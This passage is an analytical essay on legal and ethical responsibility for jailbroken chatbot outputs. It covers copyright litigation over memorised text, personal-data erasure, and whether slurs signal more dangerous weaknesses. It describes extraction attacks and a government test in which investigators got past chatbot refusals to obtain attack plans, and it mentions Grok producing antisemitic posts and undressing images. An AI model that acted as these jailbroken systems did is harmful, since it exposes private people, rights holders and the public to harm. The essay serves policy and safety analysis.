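The second premise has some support in US law, which distinguishes making a copy from helping someone else to make one. Cablevision, a cable company, ran a video recorder for its customers on its own premises, and in 2008 a US appeals court held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy, not the company. A developer could argue that a jailbreaker likewise makes the copy. But Cablevision's customers recorded programmes as they were broadcast, whereas a chatbot's weights contain a memorised text before the user types anything.

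In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over lyrics that Claude had produced. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users, because the only users the complaint identified as having obtained the lyrics were the publishers' own agents, and rights holders don't infringe their own copyright. A rights holder's own jailbreak can thus show that a model has memorised a song, but not that any other user has obtained it. In October 2025 the judge let an amended version of the claims proceed.

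Evidence about outputs also mattered in the US case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The authors who sued didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

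Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. He treated the results of this adversarial testing as useful evidence, and they helped Meta. They fit Cooper and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The owner of the rights to *Harry Potter* would have had much stronger evidence.

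### Whether the weights are a copy

In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that copying can happen before any user is involved. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. They argue that if someone can extract a long, nearly exact passage from a model, the model is a copy of that passage, just as a hard disk is a copy of the files on it. On this view, the prompt reveals a copy that already exists. Such a copy does not necessarily infringe copyright, because fair use may excuse it.

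If a model's weights contain a copy of a copyrighted text, a company can't avoid responsibility for that copy by blaming a jailbreaker. Every download of published weights would make another copy.

OpenAI argued in a Munich court that its models learn patterns from the whole training set and do not store particular texts. A related objection is that a model may produce a passage only once in a thousand tries, unlike a hard disk, which returns the same file every time. With enough tries, a model could in principle produce almost any text.

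The probabilities weaken this objection. A 50-token passage with a probability of 0.1% is at least a trillion times as likely as the ordinary passages of the new novel that Cooper and colleagues used as a control, and luck can't explain that difference. But the law has no agreed minimum probability, and a court might reasonably treat a passage that appears in half of all replies differently from one that takes thousands of attempts to obtain.

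The Munich court accepted that the weights contained a copy of the lyrics, and some legal scholars agree, according to the law professor Förster (2026). *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the same court reached a similar conclusion about Suno, a company whose model generates music, and ordered it to pay damages. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in compressed and slightly altered form (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

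The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicts a British one. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. The two courts may disagree less about the law than these results suggest, because the London judge proceeded on the basis that the model stored none of the photographs, while the Munich judges had evidence that people could extract the songs.

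The table shows how far the main cases have gone.

| Case | Output at issue | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* v. OpenAI (US) | Near-copies of articles | No final ruling | The main copyright claims survived a motion to dismiss in April 2025 |
| *Concord* v. Anthropic (US) | Song lyrics | No final ruling on the outputs | Claims about users' infringement went ahead in October 2025 |
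| *Bartz* v. Anthropic (US) | None | Training was fair use; keeping pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey* v. Meta (US) | No more than 50 words of any book | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | A claim about sharing pirated files continued after the June 2025 ruling |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | Song lyrics, from simple prompts | The weights and the outputs both contained copies | Appeal pending |
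| GEMA v. Suno (Germany) | Music | The weights and the outputs both contained copies | First ruling in July 2026 |
| *Like Company* v. Google (EU) | News articles found online | A court adviser's opinion only | Judgment to come |

The Munich Higher Regional Court is hearing the OpenAI appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

### Shared responsibility

The third premise is the weakest, because two parties can both be responsible for the same harm. A bank that leaves its vault unlocked has failed its customers even though the burglar is a criminal. Developers can reply that no safeguard is perfect, and that this reasoning could make them liable for every successful jailbreak, however skilled the attacker.

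*Like Company*, the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, suggests a middle position. A Hungarian publisher complained that Gemini had reproduced its news articles. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, proposed that a chatbot's provider should be responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

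By that standard, a developer would be responsible for text that gets past a token safeguard, but perhaps not for text that a determined attacker extracts despite a serious one. The number of attempts needed could help distinguish these cases. In the book experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced *Harry Potter* without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 took thousands of attempts to start doing so.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advises that EU law generally allows developers to train on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, though he describes some of his views on training as provisional. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and it concerns articles that Gemini found on the web, not text stored in its weights.

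The argument that users are responsible is strongest for content the model composes. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a hateful post chooses the target and the purpose, and usually has to publish the text before it hurts anyone. The developer bears more of the blame when a trivial disguise is enough to get a harmful request through, or when the chatbot posts the reply itself. xAI blamed its own instructions to Grok for the chatbot's antisemitic posts in July 2025, so users weren't solely responsible for them.

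### Personal data and the right to erasure

If a model's weights contain personal data such as names and phone numbers, European data protection law requires the company responsible to have a legal basis for keeping it there. The people concerned may also have a right to have it corrected or erased.

In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records mathematical relationships between them, and the authority reasoned that these tokens no longer refer to anyone in particular. It also thought that extracting personal data could require disproportionate effort. On this view, people's data protection rights apply to what users type and what the chatbot replies, but not to the model itself, and unlawful training would not automatically make using the model unlawful.

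The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024*, published that December. It said regulators must assess each model individually. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant:

- that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model;
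- that someone could obtain such data through prompts, intentionally or not.

Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can also look at how well the model resists known attacks, including attempts to make it reproduce training data.

The Board's approach fits the experiments better. The repeated-word attack, for example, got real contact details from ChatGPT at little cost. Hamburg's argument about fragments would also exclude digital photographs of faces, which are personal data even though they consist of numbers that individually refer to nobody. Its argument about effort is stronger, because many reported leaks may be inferences from clues in the prompt.

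Under the Board's test, a company can't dismiss every jailbreak as the user's act, because a prompt that anyone can copy from a forum is a means people are reasonably likely to use. An attack that takes experts weeks may not be, unless the data is valuable enough to justify the effort.

If a model does hold someone's phone number, erasing it could mean several things. The company could delete the number from the data it will use to train the next model, which leaves the current one unchanged. It could retrain the current model without the number, which is expensive, or try unlearning, which is unreliable. It could also add a filter that stops the chatbot from giving out the number but leaves it in the weights.

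A reliable filter might be enough under Hamburg's view, because the person's rights concern the output. Under the Board's view, filtering may not count as erasure if the number is still reasonably easy to extract, but it would help because the Board considers how likely extraction is in practice.

Filters can also hide too much. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and could block it only by blocking other information about him.

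The Board said regulators could order a company that had trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the whole model, provided the order was proportionate. Erasing a model that millions of people use would be hard to justify if the only problem were one phone number. If the company has published the weights, it can't erase the number from copies that others have downloaded.

Erasing data from the model also doesn't stop the chatbot from giving out a number that it finds online or makes up, though the person affected may still have a right to have this stopped.

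### "It is available anyway"

The second argument is that a jailbreak adds little, because hateful and sexual text is easy to find and anyone can run an open model to write more. This holds only if the same material is available elsewhere and another source of it causes little extra harm. The second condition often fails even when the first is met.

Someone who only wants to flood a forum with insults doesn't need to jailbreak a better model. GPT-4chan needed no jailbreak, and small open models wrote hate readily in the HateBench experiments. A better model may write more persuasively or in more languages, which matters for subtle propaganda.

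**Personal targeting.** A threatening message about a particular woman, or a fake nude picture of her, doesn't exist until someone makes it. Determined abusers can already find tools for making the pictures, since most of the open image-editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress women on request. Another tool can still do a lot of extra harm if it is convenient and comes with a ready audience. Grok users flooded X with such images once the popular chatbot would make them.

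**Minors.** The easy availability of pornography online is a poor reason to let a chatbot write it for a child who uses the same app for homework. Unlike a video, a chatbot can also adapt to the child. Britain has required pornography sites to check ages since July 2025, and as other sources become harder for children to reach, a chatbot without an effective age check becomes a larger part of the problem. Sexual images of minors are illegal however many already exist, so their availability does not justify generating more.

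**Copyrighted books.** Few readers will pay for thousands of requests to get an imperfect copy of a novel that pirate sites offer free. The free copies are therefore quite a strong reason to expect few lost sales of famous books, but they are a weaker defence in court, since one person's piracy doesn't give a company permission to copy. Szpunar's test for news articles is whether the reply recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. A long extract can meet that test even if another website has copied the same article.

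Models that recite copyrighted text may also be a smaller threat to authors than models that produce new writing. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria worried more about models flooding the market with competing books than about recitation. Those books could hurt authors even if no one jailbroke a model or extracted text from it.

The argument that the information is already public is weakest for private phone numbers. Some numbers aren't online at all, and others are technically public but hard to find, such as the old number that ChatGPT gave Matt Novak. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that people had a privacy interest in criminal records compiled by the FBI, even though the individual records were public in courthouses and police stations across the country. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that comes from records being hard to find. A chatbot removes this protection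 by letting people get a number with one question instead of a long search.

The harm from leaking personal data depends on whose data it is. Giving out a plumber's advertised number does no harm, but revealing the address of someone in hiding could lead to their death. Averaging the harm across all leaks would hide the few that matter most.

### "A small failure predicts a large one"

The third argument is that a jailbroken slur matters beyond its own harm because it is evidence of a more dangerous weakness. Refusal training protects against both slurs and instructions for weapons. If a prompt can defeat it for slurs, the argument goes, a similar prompt can defeat it for weapons instructions.

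Jailbreaks carry over between subjects, as the fan-fiction prompts showed, but developers often add safeguards for dangerous subjects. Someone who gets Claude to write a slur may have defeated only its refusal training, while a request for help making a nerve agent would still have to get past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Even a model that agrees to help with a weapon may not know enough to do so.

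Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot will give serious help with a weapon after a jailbreak. In this invented example, 90% of chatbots with that weakness also write slurs when jailbroken, and so do 60% of chatbots without it. If the tester obtains a slur, the chance of the serious weakness becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

The tester has learned little from the slur. If the chatbot had resisted, the estimated chance that it has the serious weakness would have fallen to about 6%, so resisting is the more informative result in this example. If the same safeguard covered both subjects, perhaps only 10% of chatbots without the serious weakness would write slurs, and obtaining one would then raise the estimate to 69%.

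How strongly a slur warns of more dangerous outputs depends on how much the safeguards against the two overlap. A slur is stronger evidence that an app might also help with weapons if the app relies on refusal training alone than if it has separate weapons classifiers. The evidence is weaker still if the developer has deliberately relaxed its rules on offensive language, because the slur then reflects a policy choice.

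A US government test shows that serious failures do happen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four gave its investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out a violent attack, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), made public in November.

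The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the information was workable. This check makes the test more convincing than a study in which another language model judges whether a reply looks dangerous.

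GAO tried only one of two scenarios on each chatbot, so its results can't show how often such attempts succeed or which company's safeguards are best. The companies may have changed their products since the spring. GAO reports that officials from all four companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

The test weakens the claim that developers reliably block the most dangerous requests even if they sometimes miss offensive ones. It doesn't directly show that a model's production of slurs predicts such failures, because GAO did not compare the two. The test's scenarios also involved conventional attacks, which classifiers built for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not cover. A model that is well protected against requests about nerve agents may therefore be less well protected against requests about other kinds of violence.
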